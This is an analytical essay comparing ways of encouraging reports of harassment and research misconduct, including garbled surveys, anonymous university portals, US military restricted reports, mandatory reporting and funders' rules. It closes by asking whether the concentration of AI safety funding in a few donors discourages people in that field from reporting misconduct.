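The Bangladeshi results show how much a reporting rate depends on who is willing to disclose misconduct in the survey. Of the workers who told an interviewer directly that their supervisor had sexually harassed them, 68 per cent said they had also reported it inside the factory. This remarkably high rate probably overstates reporting among all harassed workers, because people willing to tell an interviewer are more likely to tell their employer.

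About 1.9 per cent of all the workers who answered directly had reported sexual harassment internally. If 7.7 per cent is closer to the true share of targets, the reporting rate is about 24 per cent. The same calculation lowers the reporting rate for physical harassment from 52 to about 17 per cent. Even these rates may be too high, because some targets probably said "no" despite the garbling.

Boudreau and colleagues also conclude that targets are isolated, which would make an escrow that needs two reports about the same man less useful. In 40 per cent of teams, at least one worker reported sexual harassment, but only 8 per cent of those teams had a second. This probably understates how often targets share a harasser, because the calculation uses about seven workers per team, whereas the eligible teams had about 53 members on average. If 7.7 per cent of a team that size had experienced sexual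 harassment, there would be about four targets, and a sample of seven would usually miss most of them.

### Anonymous portals at universities

In May 2017 the University of Cambridge opened an online form where students, staff and visitors could anonymously report harassment, hate crime and sexual misconduct. According to the university's *Report on anonymous reporting of harassment, hate crime and sexual misconduct* (2018), the form had only multiple-choice questions and did not verify who was answering. It warned users that the university could not investigate or take individual action based on their answers, so an entry was a disclosure and not a formal report.

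The University of Cambridge's form had received 173 reports by the end of January 2018. Within weeks of the university announcing this figure in February, 76 more arrived, bringing the total to 249. At that point, the university counted six formal complaints since the start of the previous term. By the end of September, the form had received 316 reports, 104 of which described sex or a sexual act without consent.

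BBC News' *Cambridge University admits 'significant' sexual misconduct problem* notes that the university saw the first total as evidence both of a serious problem and of students' confidence to come forward. Graham Virgo, then Cambridge's pro-vice-chancellor for education, cites a former chief psychologist at the Ministry of Justice in *Breaking the Science* who thought that trust in universities would stay low until reports reached triple figures. Virgo also linked a spike in reports to the launch of an awareness campaign in October 2017. Publicity can produce such a spike without any change in how often people are harassed.

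An increase in portal entries does not mean that the reporting rate has risen. The entries are not formal reports, some concern events from years earlier, and a target and two witnesses may each describe the same incident. A university with 300 incidents a year and six formal complaints has a reporting rate of 2 per cent. Suppose it opens a portal that receives 200 entries in the first year, and two people who would have complained formally use the portal instead, leaving four formal complaints. The university now has over 30 times as many entries and complaints combined as it had complaints before, but its reporting rate has fallen to 1.3 per cent.

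The Cambridge form did collect useful information about why people had not complained formally. Before the campaign, 52 per cent of users said nothing would be done. After it, 11 per cent of those describing recent incidents said so. The share who worried about retaliation by the perpetrator fell from 50 to 35 per cent. About 40 per cent said they could not prove what had happened, both before and after the campaign.

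The university took the falling figures as a sign of growing confidence. That may be right, but the first group included people describing events from long before, the second group was small, and both groups included only people who chose the anonymous form.

Of the first 173 reports, only two were from students complaining about staff, while 119 were from students complaining about other students (TheJournal.ie, 2018). Students meet far more students than professors, so the imbalance may mean little. The problem of the three-person laboratory could also explain it, although a form with no room for details should have made students with complaints about staff feel safer than a letter would.

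Several other universities had introduced similar tools by February 2018, and some English universities used Cambridge's list of reasons in theirs. The totals from these tools are just as hard to interpret without surveys from before and after each tool was introduced.

### Acting on anonymous and garbled answers

Garbled answers can show that a factory or university has a problem, but they cannot justify punishing anyone. If a blameless supervisor has ten workers and the computer has a 20 per cent chance of changing each "no" to a "yes", there is an 89 per cent chance that he will have at least one recorded complaint. Even if dismissal required five or more complaints, about three in every hundred such supervisors would lose their jobs. Milder measures, such as sending a supervisor on a training course, do less harm when they are applied to the wrong person.

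Boudreau and colleagues suggest starting with mild consequences, adding enough noise that people are willing to complain, and only then making the consequences more severe. They warn that managers may respond to the noise with harsher threats and that workers may learn to accuse innocent managers, neither of which a single survey can test for.

Cashman points out that an anonymous survey is enough when someone can act on the total, but that it does not bring together people willing to make an accusation under their own names.

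An anonymous report about one person at least identifies a suspect, but it is hard to investigate. The dean cannot ask the writer what she meant, who else was there or whether she has kept any messages. An anonymous mailbox that let the dean send her questions would help, provided she kept replying.

Anonymous reporting would not solve the problem of fairness to the accused. A professor accused of touching "a student" at some time last year cannot show that he was abroad or produce emails that contradict the accusation. If the dean gives him the date and place so that he can defend himself, the professor will probably know who complained. Confidential reporting has the same weakness at this stage, although the dean can at least question the student before deciding whether to go further.

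Some allegations of research misconduct avoid this conflict. Any reader of a published paper could have sent an unsigned message reporting that two of its images are identical. The university can examine the original files without knowing who sent the message, and the accused scientist can answer the charge by producing them. If the allegation is about unpublished data that only three people have seen, the sender is much easier to identify.

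## Who receives the report and what it sets off

A student who is ready to give her name still has to choose whom to tell. The head of her department may be a friend of her adviser and may have to open an investigation even if the student does not want one. A counsellor who has never met the adviser may act only with her permission. Recipients differ in how independent they are of the accused and the employer, and in how much control the reporter keeps over what happens next.

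A recipient who does not need the accused's grants or goodwill has less reason to ignore a complaint, so independence mainly eases the worry that reporting is futile. Giving reporters control over whether a complaint proceeds mainly reduces their fear, because they can stop before the accused learns anything. It can be hard to offer both independence and control, because an outside investigator may refuse to drop a serious case, and a counsellor who follows the student's wishes usually has no power to discipline anyone.

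### Restricted reports in the US military

Since 2005, US service members who experience a sexual assault have been able to choose between two kinds of report. An unrestricted report goes to criminal investigators, and the commander learns of it. A restricted report goes only to a response coordinator, a victim advocate or a health-care provider. The service member can get treatment, counselling and legal advice, but the report does not trigger an investigation or notify the commander.

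The staff who take a restricted report record few details and do not ask who the suspect is. The target can make the report unrestricted at any time. The US Department of War's latest statistics, in *Appendix B*, show 3,574 restricted reports in the 2025 financial year. Of these, 598 (17 per cent) became unrestricted, down from 23 per cent in 2019.

People who keep this control cannot request a fast transfer to another unit or base, because that requires an unrestricted report. The services approved 667 of 687 such requests in 2025. A student who confides in a counsellor may face the same problem, since the university can hardly find her a new adviser without learning that something is wrong with the current one.

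The Department of War's *Annual Report on Sexual Assault in the Military* (2026) compares the number of reports with a survey estimate of how many active-duty members were sexually assaulted in the past year.

| Year | Estimated number assaulted | Reports | Estimated share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 19,300 | 2,532 | 13% |
| 2012 | 26,000 | 2,828 | 11% |
| 2014 | 20,300 | 4,744 | 23% |
| 2016 | 14,900 | 4,794 | 32% |
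| 2018 | 20,500 | 6,053 | 30% |
| 2021 | 35,900 | 7,260 | 20% |
| 2023 | 29,000 | 7,266 | 25% |
| 2025 | 20,500 | 6,843 | 33% |

The rise between 2012 and 2014 is the most convincing. Reports increased by 68 per cent while the estimated number of people assaulted fell, so a larger share of them seem to have come forward. But restricted reports had already existed for seven years by 2012, when only 11 per cent came forward, so something else must have changed as well. The apparent fall between 2018 and 2021 means little, because the department changed its survey questions and warns against comparing estimates from before and after the change.

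The latest rise is much less encouraging than it looks. Reports fell by 6 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and the share rose only because the estimated number of people assaulted fell by 29 per cent. If that number had stayed at 29,000, the share for 2025 would have been 24 per cent. The campaign group Protect Our Defenders cautions in *New Pentagon Report Claims Progress* (2026) that fear of reporting may explain the new figures. Fear could easily reduce the number of reports, but it could explain the survey results too only if it made people less willing to disclose an assault in a confidential questionnaire. The experiment with garment workers suggests this is possible.

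The percentages probably overstate how many assaults lead to a report. The survey covers only the past year, but the reports include assaults from any point in a person's military service. If a fifth of the 2025 reports concerned earlier years, the share would be 27 per cent instead of 33. About 2,600 of the reports were still restricted at the end of the year. Without them, the share falls to about 21 per cent, which is fairer to compare with rates of formal reports elsewhere.

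Restricted reports account for about three-quarters of the growth in total reports since 2016, but they may not have led to more investigations. Without the option, some of the 3,574 people who used it in 2025 would have made an unrestricted report and the rest would have made none. The option increased the number of investigations only if fewer than 17 per cent of those people would have made an unrestricted report, and nobody knows the true figure. Even if it reduced investigations, it probably brought many people to medical care and counselling sooner.

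The evidence that restricted reports raise reporting is moderate at best, because the whole military adopted them together, leaving no similar group without them to compare, and the services changed many other things over the same period. For example, since December 2023 prosecutors outside the accused's chain of command, called special trial counsel, have decided whether to prosecute most new sexual assault cases, a decision commanders used to make. The change made the process more independent, but only 44 per cent of women surveyed in 2025 trusted these prosecutors to treat them fairly, compared with 65 per cent of men.

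A high reporting rate for assault is also weak evidence that other misconduct in the same organisation gets reported. The department estimates that about 84,400 active-duty members experienced sexual harassment in 2025, and it received 2,936 complaints, or roughly 3.5 for every 100 members harassed. Many of the incidents may have been too minor for a complaint. But among women whose attacker had harassed them before the assault, only 6 per cent had complained about the harassment by then.

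### Rules that oblige staff to report

Mandatory reporting rules take the decision to report away from the target. If a student tells a lecturer that a professor assaulted her, the lecturer has to inform the university even if she asks him not to. The criminologist Christina Mancini told her university's news service (VCU, 2016) that these rules extend child-protection policies that became popular in the 1980s.

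There is a good case for such rules. Many of the women interviewed for the National Academies had told a supervisor who sympathised and then did nothing. A supervisor who is required to pass on what he hears cannot ignore it. An office that receives every account may also notice that students in three departments have named the same man, and can act before he harms another student.

Most US universities have adopted broader reporting rules than federal law required. Title IX guidance from 2001 covered "responsible employees", roughly those who had, or who a student could reasonably believe had, the authority to deal with harassment or a duty to report it. A 2020 regulation let universities decide which employees had to report. A 2024 regulation would have extended the duty to almost everyone who teaches, advises or manages, but a federal judge struck it down. Holland, Howard Valdivia and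 Driessen (2025) recount this history in *A mixed method examination of support for two college sexual assault mandatory reporting policy approaches* and expect the rules to keep changing.

The best-known review of the subject is *Compelled Disclosure of College Sexual Assault* (Holland, Cortina and Freyd, 2018). It examined the policies of 150 randomly chosen universities, with equal numbers of large, medium and small institutions, according to the University of Oregon's *Study challenges reasoning behind sexual assault policies*. NASPA, an association for student affairs staff, reports that 97 per cent of the universities required some employees to report a student's disclosure of sexual assault, and 69 per cent required all of them to do so. The review found limited evidence that these policies helped anyone and some evidence that they did harm. It fairly criticised universities for adopting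 the policies so widely, but a lack of evidence of benefit does not show that they fail.

Later research has examined whether students would say less to staff who have to report. Newins, Bernstein and colleagues (2018), in *Title IX Mandated Reporting*, surveyed 783 students at one university. Of these, 17 per cent said that knowing about the rule made them less likely to tell a member of staff about an assault, 29 per cent said it made them more likely, and 54 per cent said it made no difference. On these answers alone, the rule would encourage more students than it deterred. But students who had already experienced an assault had more than twice the odds of other students of saying that it made them less likely, rather than more likely, to disclose. Their answers matter most because they know what the decision involves.

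Poole and Gray's *Mandatory Reporting* (2025) compared students' views of three versions of the rule. According to Holland and colleagues, students preferred the version that let the survivor decide. Those who had experienced an assault, or who distrusted universities, said they would be less likely to report under the version that covered all staff. Sears-Greer and Meston found that students were less likely to say they would report some kinds of assault if all employees had to pass the report on than if all employees kept it confidential.

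Holland, Howard Valdivia and Driessen asked 1,045 people to choose between a rule that ignores the survivor's wishes and one that requires her consent. Overall, 61 per cent preferred consent, but the share was 68 per cent among students and 49 per cent among other adults. Supporters of consent mostly wrote about the survivor's choices and well-being. Of the 157 people who gave reasons to do with crime and punishment, 146 chose the rule that ignores the survivor's wishes. Survivors were slightly more likely than others to want consent (64 against 58 per cent), but the difference disappeared after adjustment for gender, trust in universities and student status.

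These studies make it plausible that mandatory reporting deters some of the people it should help. They do not show how many, because participants answered questions about hypothetical disclosures and preferences, and most of the studies relied on volunteers. A stronger test would compare what students actually told staff before and after a university introduced the rule.

Even then, the number of reports would be a misleading measure of success. Suppose 40 of 100 students who experience an assault would tell a member of staff, and half of those 40 want the university to know. If staff respect the students' wishes, the university receives 20 reports. Suppose a mandatory rule then deters ten students from telling any staff, and staff pass on 85 per cent of what they hear, close to the share who told Newins and her colleagues they would. The university now receives about 25 reports, about a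 quarter more than before, but ten more students are coping without help from staff.

Texas has one of the strictest reporting requirements. A state law passed in 2019 requires all university employees to report sexual harassment, assault, dating violence and stalking involving students or staff, according to *SB 212*, a page from TJC, a Texas college. Employees who fail to report can face criminal charges. Soon after the law took effect, the University of Texas at Dallas had seen only a "marginal" increase in reports, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Under new Texas law college employees could be fired and charged*. This is very weak evidence about the law's effect on reporting, since it is one university's early impression.

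A report that the target did not want may also lead to no action. Abilene Christian University, in Texas, received 36 reports under the law in 2025–26 and investigated one, according to its *Summary Data Report* (2026). The others may have concerned people outside the university, or targets who declined to take part. *Reporting is not supporting* (Holland, Hutchison and colleagues, 2021) cites data from New York in which only about a quarter of reported cases led anyone to seek a university conduct process. If the target will not give evidence, the office often learns that something happened but can do little about it.

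Under these rules, people can also trigger a report without meaning to complain. At many universities, a lecturer has to report an assault that a student mentions in an essay, even if it happened before the student enrolled. Students may not know which staff have to report. *Student Knowledge of University Confidential Resources and Title IX Training Effectiveness* cites research that found universities' web pages on the subject confusing and sometimes inaccurate.

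Staff are at risk too. A postdoc who learns that the head of her laboratory has harassed a student may have to report him, even though he decides whether to renew her contract. She can say that the rule left her no choice, which may soften his anger but does not reduce his power over her.

Holland, Hutchison and colleagues propose replacing mandatory reporting with a duty to support the target. Staff would have to listen, explain the options and ask whether she wants to report, and would pass on her account only if she agreed. This would stop a supervisor from ignoring a student who wants action, which is the strongest reason for mandatory reporting. It would not help the university detect a repeat offender whose targets all decline to report. A compromise is to require reports only from senior managers and to make clear who they are.

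### A duty to report research misconduct

Some ethicists want codes of conduct to oblige scientists to report research misconduct. The US National Academy of Sciences already holds that a scientist who witnesses it must act, whereas European guidelines tend to leave the choice to the witness. The usual argument for requiring reports is that unreported fraud misleads other scientists, can harm patients and reduces public trust in research.

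But an argument about consequences has to count what happens to the witness, and how likely her report is to achieve anything. The 2017 survey of eight European universities provides some evidence on both. Researchers described 148 cases in which they had to decide whether to do something about misconduct:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The witness acted, and it clearly succeeded | 30 |
| The witness acted, with mixed results | 36 |
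| The witness acted, and it failed | 58 |
| The witness did nothing | 24 |

Half of those who did nothing feared the consequences for themselves. One was a doctoral student whose boss had engaged in several questionable practices for years. She thought that she could lose her chance at the degree if she reported her boss, and that the university would side with the boss, as it had in past lawsuits. Under a duty to report, she would have had to risk her career to make a report she expected to fail.

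Her fear may have been reasonable. Of the 58 failures, 27 involved a report, and 18 of these ended badly for somebody on the reporting side. The 27 leave out every report that succeeded, so this two-thirds share does not apply to reports in general. Horbach and colleagues analysed accounts from the same survey and classed far fewer as having negative consequences. The survey probably missed people who had lost their jobs.

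A duty to report also obscures the options between reporting and doing nothing. Witnesses in the survey could, for example, confront the person responsible or refuse to work with him again. These steps can sometimes solve the problem at less risk, but they may leave the next collaborator unaware of it. On this view, institutions should make reporting safe and effective before they make it compulsory.

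The argument is persuasive for doctoral students and postdocs but much weaker for professors with permanent posts, who have less to lose and are more likely to get a result. A university could therefore place the duty to report on senior staff alone. That would also avoid deterring junior witnesses who hesitate. A student who has a duty to report and waits a year can no longer come forward without admitting that she broke the rules herself.

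### Bodies outside the university

A university that investigates its own professors may lose money and reputation if it finds against them. An outside body does not have this conflict of interest. Research on campus crime statistics suggests that the conflict affects how universities handle reports. Federal law requires universities to publish the number of sexual assaults on and near campus, and the Department of Education sometimes audits the figures.

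Campus Safety Magazine's *Study Shows Colleges Continue to Underreport Sexual Assault* (2015) describes research on universities with at least 10,000 students between 2001 and 2012. Universities recorded about 44 per cent more sexual assaults during an audit, but the number fell back afterwards. Security Magazine reports that 31 universities were audited, that their figures for robbery, burglary and aggravated assault did not rise in the same way, and that fines had no lasting effect.

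The most likely explanation is that universities counted assaults more carefully while they were being audited. Publicity about an audit could also have encouraged students to come forward, but it is less clear why that effect would end as soon as the auditors left. The study is therefore useful mainly as evidence of how universities treat the reports they receive, with very little to show whether outside scrutiny makes targets more willing to report.

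Creating an office to receive reports does not by itself get people to report. In *Sexual harassment at medical schools*, a survey of German medical students, every faculty offered counselling for discrimination and harassment, yet only 304 of the 2,392 students who had experienced sexual harassment (12.7 per cent) had formally reported an incident.

Since February 2025, students in Australia have been able to take complaints about universities and other higher education providers to an outside body, the National Student Ombudsman. These include complaints about how a provider responded to sexual violence. The ombudsman can investigate and recommend changes, but it cannot force a university to make them. It is open to doctoral students but not to postdocs with complaints about their employment.

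The number of complaints the ombudsman receives in its first years is a poor measure of whether it has made students more willing to report. There is no earlier figure to compare it with, and the total mixes harassment with disputes about fees and course administration. Some students will also have complained to their university already, so their cases are not new reports. A large total would show that many students know about the ombudsman and think it worth trying. Only anonymous surveys from before and after 2025 could show whether more targets of harassment report it.

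In a statement published by Future Campus, the Early- and Mid-Career Researcher Forum proposes an outside watchdog that would cover researchers too. It would take over serious cases that universities fail to resolve, keep track of past incidents and rank institutions by their performance. But a prominent researcher would still review grants and write references after an outside investigation closed. And if the ranking used complaint counts, a university could improve its position by discouraging complaints.

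### Funders

A funder can hurt a successful scientist more than most complaints offices can, because it can take away their grant. Since October 2018, the US National Science Foundation has required universities to notify it within ten working days if they find that a lead scientist on one of its grants has committed harassment, or if they suspend the scientist over an allegation. The foundation can then ask for a replacement, or reduce or end the grant.

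The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has had a similar requirement since 2022. Universities must tell the agency within 30 days if they discipline or remove a senior scientist for harassment, bullying or retaliation. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, adopted rules on bullying and harassment in 2018 and can bar offenders from applying for grants.

Funders are outside the university but not fully independent of it in practice. They mostly rely on the university to investigate and to tell them the result, even though it may lose a grant if it finds misconduct. Individuals can also report directly to the NIH, but the agency normally takes the matter up with the university, which may be the institution the reporter was trying to avoid. The reporter has little control over what the agency or the university does next.

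A funder's penalty can also harm people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a doctoral student thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the university will uphold her complaint and, if it does, a 30 per cent chance that the funder will end the grant that pays her. By her estimate, she has an 18 per cent chance of losing her salary if she complains. If the grant also pays four colleagues, they run the same risk and may urge her to keep quiet.

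The Australian forum proposes making evidence of bullying grounds for ending a grant, but also letting institutions replace an abusive leader without losing money. Replacement is much better for the student, who could lose funding if the grant ended. It may be impossible in a tiny speciality where nobody else can run the project, so funders could also promise to pay trainees until they find another supervisor.

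The number of scientists a funder has removed from grants would show that its rules have consequences, which might persuade some targets that reporting is not futile. But a rise in removals would not necessarily mean that more targets had reported, because the number can also rise when universities pass on cases they used to keep to themselves.

### How the arrangements compare

The table ranks the arrangements by the strength of the evidence that they make people more willing to come forward, strongest first. Only the evidence for hard garbling comes from a randomised experiment, and it concerns answers to an interviewer, not formal reports.

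| Arrangement | Independence of the recipient | Reporter's control | Evidence that it raises reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard garbling | High if outsiders run the survey | Can deny having complained | Fairly strong for survey answers, none for formal reports |
| Restricted reports | Partial | High | Moderate: the share reported rose, but with no comparison group |
| Escrows | High if a third party runs them | High until a match | Weak: users reported more often, but they chose to use it |
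| Anonymous portals | Usually low | High, but little action follows | Weak: many entries, no survey before and after |
| Mandatory reporting | Usually low | Very low | Weak and mixed: mostly hypothetical answers |
| Outside ombudsman | High | Moderate | Very weak: no comparison over time |
| Funders' rules | Partial, since the employer investigates | Low | Very weak: removals do not measure reporting |

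## How dependence on a few funders could affect reporting in AI safety

Much AI safety research takes place in small non-profit organisations that depend on grants. If a few funders pay for most of them, an employee who accuses someone close to a funder may risk her own career and her colleagues' jobs. A doctoral student who accuses her adviser is in a similar position. The claim that dependence on funders keeps people in AI safety from reporting misconduct rests more on inference than on evidence.

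### Who pays for the work

The largest funder outside companies and governments is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who give or seek grants, lists what each main funder gave in 2025 and how much it may give in 2026. The table adds each funder's share of the total.

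| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 72% | $1,000m | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250m | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | 11% | $200m | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30m | 5% | $100m | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | – | $100m | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | 6% | $64m | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | $45m | 2% |
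| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | 3% | $40m | 2% |
| Five smaller funders | $17m | 3% | $53m | 3% |
| Total | $566m | | $1,852m | |

Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of each share. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. For AI safety, this number is about 1.8 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026, so the field is becoming less dependent on one funder but still depends on very few.

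Many of the figures are rough. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI grants by November 2026. If it gave nothing, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62 per cent. There is no 2025 figure for Astralis, but it spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If it spent $30 million of that in 2025, Coefficient's share for the year would drop to about 69 per cent.

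Coefficient Giving's total is also uncertain, because its public database omits some grants. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2025 and will likely commit over $1 billion in 2026. Some of these commitments cover several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years.

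Manifund also warns that it counts some money twice. For example, Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. These overlaps are small compared with the total. Moskovitz's funding outside Coefficient matters more. He also pays for $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Together with Coefficient's billion, these sums make up 56 per cent of the total. But not all of Coefficient's money is his, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that funding from other donors more than doubled in 2025.

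Few people decide how to spend this money. Coefficient has 43 staff on teams that focus on AI. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. According to Coefficient's recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

### The argument from academia

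The argument that dependence on funders discourages reporting in AI safety, much as dependence on advisers may do in universities, has five premises:

1. A few funders control most of the opportunities.
2. People in the field know this.
3. A report about someone close to a funder would reach that funder.
4. The funder, or someone close to it, might react against the person who reported.
5. She would have few good alternatives.

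There is good evidence that funding is concentrated, but a career depends on more than funding. Companies and governments also employ safety researchers, so concentration matters most to people who want to work at non-profits. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

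People in AI safety probably know who pays for their field, since applicants can read a ranked list of funders. A man who is paid to advise wealthy donors on where to give has described strategy meetings at which organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. His work and his wish for more large funders give him an interest in the subject, but his account is plausible.

It is less certain that a funder would hear about a report. A frightened employer or the accused himself might tell the funder, and word could also travel through formal consultation. In 2026 SFF's organisers asked a panel of nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose likely effects were in dispute. The panel had no vote, but an organisation on such a panel could employ the man an applicant had accused, and he might influence its opinion without her knowing.

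Some people also work with more than one funder. The head of the Transformative AI Fund evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons, and the founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences on AI safety. These overlaps are not improper and may well improve decisions, but they make it easy for the same story about a person to reach funders that look independent in the table.

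The evidence is weakest on how a funder would react to a report. Manifund describes one case, from October 2026, in which SFF withdrew the rest of a recommended grant over the recipient's public statements, which SFF called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". This is poor evidence that a funder would punish someone for reporting harassment, because a funder that acts on its values might equally cut off a harasser.

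Retaliation by a funder would be especially hard to detect, because funders reject many good applications anyway. One small fund described by Manifund supported 33 of 581 proposals in 2026.

### When the harasser's organisation funds her employer

Sarah H, who had researched how institutions deal with sexual assault, described a hypothetical case in a comment on richard_ngo's *Brainstorming ways to make EA safer and more inclusive* (2022). A prominent leader in effective altruism harasses a woman who works for a small organisation that gets significant funding from his organisation. Her boss is his close friend, and most of her friends belong to the movement. She wants to speak up without losing her job, her employer's funding or her friends.

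A person's expected loss from retaliation is the chance of retaliation, times the share of her opportunities the retaliator controls, times the value of all her opportunities. Suppose that the man she would report works for Coefficient, that there is a 50 per cent chance he will retaliate, and that she wants a career at non-profits, which she values at 100 units. As in the earlier example, she expects a benefit of 20 units from reporting and 5 units of effort and distress. She should therefore report if her expected loss from retaliation is below 15 units.

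The size of the funder affects her decision much less than whether its staff would act on a colleague's grievance. If the man she would report directs $30 million a year and his colleagues ignore his grudge, he controls about 1.6 per cent of the money in the table for 2026. Her expected loss is then less than 1 unit, so reporting is better for her. If he can turn all of Coefficient against her, he controls 54 per cent and her expected loss is 27 units, so silence is better for her.

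Rules on conflicts of interest can protect someone who reports a grantmaker, even if the funder stays just as large. A grantmaker who has no say over grants to his friends, or to anyone who has accused him, cannot use the whole organisation's power. Sarah H called for explicit policies like this. In the same discussion, the head of a mentoring charity said she had to declare a conflict of interest every time she applied for funding, so some rules already existed in 2022. But it is harder for a grantmaker to declare that he has been accused of harassment than to declare a friendship.

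If a researcher wants to report a leader at a funder, her own boss may want to keep her quiet, even if nobody at the funder has threatened anything. If the funder pays most of the salaries at her workplace, the boss may worry that any complaint will endanger everyone's job. The researcher would then be reporting to someone with both a personal and a financial reason to do nothing.

Charities that depend on individual donors face a similar problem. *Whatever it Takes* (2021) describes interviews with 36 professional fundraisers about sexual harassment by donors. The fundraisers felt harassed by donors and exploited by employers, who pressed them to do whatever it took to get the money. This is direct evidence that financial dependence can lead an employer to act against its own staff, although the sample was small and the researchers chose the interviewees deliberately rather than at random.

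However, a larger survey by Beaton and LePere-Schloop, *3 in 4 fundraisers have experienced sexual harassment on the job*, found that 27 per cent of those harassed by donors or other outsiders reported it, compared with 15 per cent of those harassed by colleagues. The survey covered 1,782 members of a professional association. In the two years before the summer of 2020, 24 per cent had been harassed by outsiders and 32 per cent by colleagues, with 14 per cent in both groups.

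Financial dependence alone would make fundraisers more reluctant to report donors than colleagues. But a donor usually has no authority over a fundraiser's daily work, and her manager may more readily believe something bad about an outsider than about a colleague. Most charities probably also have many donors. The survey does not give separate results for charities with one dominant donor, which would be the best comparison for an AI safety organisation that gets most of its budget from Coefficient.

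The woman in the hypothetical might ask for a confidential conversation instead of an investigation. Julia Wise, who worked on effective altruism's community health team, commented in the same discussion that some people who report a problem ask the team not to act on it, often because they do not want the person they reported to guess who spoke to the team.

### What people say about upsetting funders

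Several people in effective altruism have written about being afraid to upset funders. One researcher, who had also done some grantmaking, wrote that upsetting a funder could feel like a lifetime ban from almost every senior position in the movement. He knew and respected many of the funders, but they still made him nervous. He blamed this mostly on the situation, in which a few funders with similar opinions might remain dominant for decades.

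In 2021, two researchers published a critique of research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe). They wrote that senior scholars had warned them privately that people who criticised central figures could lose their funding, and that some of these scholars had tried to stop the paper. The two researchers had also lost friends and collaborators over the work. They did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

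One of them later added that the scholars' arguments had not convinced her, and that her own dealings with Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite. She worried that people lower down might hold back junior researchers because they *expected* a funder to be angry. This is a more plausible danger than a vindictive funder. A manager who discourages a complaint to protect next year's grant does the same damage whether or not the funder would have minded.

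Others think the fears are exaggerated. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who was about to join Open Philanthropy, replied that he had heard many private conversations among leaders and funders. He had looked for a case of a funder cutting somebody off for serious criticism and found none. He had unusually good access, but also a reason to think well of his future employer. A philosopher who writes a critical blog about effective altruism has said that its members invite him to speak and are more open to criticism than other academic communities he knows, though he also admitted that he had sometimes been frightened.

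Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, defended its record in *lukeprog's quick takes* with examples of staff and grantees criticising leading AI companies. A few of these people turned out not to have received its funding. More importantly, criticising an AI company is different from criticising the person who pays one's salary. A commenter agreed that Open Philanthropy worked with its own critics but thought this was much less true of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which provided most of the money.

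A software engineer in the field argued that people overestimate the danger of speaking out and should do it even if they suffer for it. He acknowledged that he could return to a job in industry and that others might not be able to. One reader had also dismissed such fears as irrational until an organisation rejected their job application because they did not share its view of the importance of the far future. The reader thought the rejection was fair. It shows that opinions can affect hiring, which is different from punishing an employee for complaining.

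Nearly all of this testimony is about criticising ideas, strategies or organisations. People could be either more or less afraid to accuse someone of harassment. A funder can reasonably consider an applicant's ideas when deciding whether to support her research, but it has no such justification for holding a harassment complaint against her, and it may want to know about the harassment. But a grantmaker who enjoys arguments about AI may react very differently when someone accuses a friend, and readers cannot judge what happened in private as they can judge an argument.

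Research misconduct falls between the two. An employee who reports that her organisation has invented results gives the funder information it needs to spend its money well. She also implies that the grantmaker chose badly, and her colleagues may lose their jobs if she is right.

Testimony quoted by Effective Altruism for Christians is closer to the question of harassment. A woman wrote that, in her field and location, a few men controlled access to shared workspace, networking events and extra funding. The article argues that such imbalances make reporting risky in a close community. This is one person's account, reported second-hand, and the quotation does not identify her field as AI safety. It suggests that people can be afraid to report those who control workspace or event invitations, as well as those who control large grants.

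### Where AI safety differs from a university

People in AI safety lack some protections that universities provide. Non-profits do not offer tenure, and many are too small to have a complaints office that is independent of the director. In the United States, Title VII covers only employers with at least 15 staff, although some state laws go further. A researcher who lives on a personal grant may have no employer, and the only organisation she can complain to may be the one that pays her. BlueDot alone had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, many to individuals.

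A university also has more sources of income. If one funder ends a professor's grant, the university still has student fees and other grants, so it can afford to keep paying the person who complained. An organisation that gets 80 per cent of its budget from one funder may have to close if that funder withdraws.

In other ways, people in AI safety are freer. An employee who leaves a non-profit does not abandon a half-finished doctorate. Skilled researchers are also in short supply. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages organisations to raise salaries to compete for staff. Under Emerson's rule, a funder has less power over a researcher it needs.

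This probably helps established researchers much more than newcomers. Someone who has never held a full-time job in the field may be one of hundreds of applicants for a small grant, and a warning from a well-known person could be enough to get her application rejected. An event organiser or office manager may also be much easier to replace than a good engineer.

AI companies offer the most valuable alternative. If half of the work that the woman in the hypothetical values is at companies or in government, outside the funder's control, Coefficient controls 27 per cent of her opportunities instead of 54 per cent. Her expected loss falls to 13.5 units, and reporting becomes worthwhile. The studies of unemployment benefits give some reason to expect this effect, since employees complained more when losing a job did them less harm.

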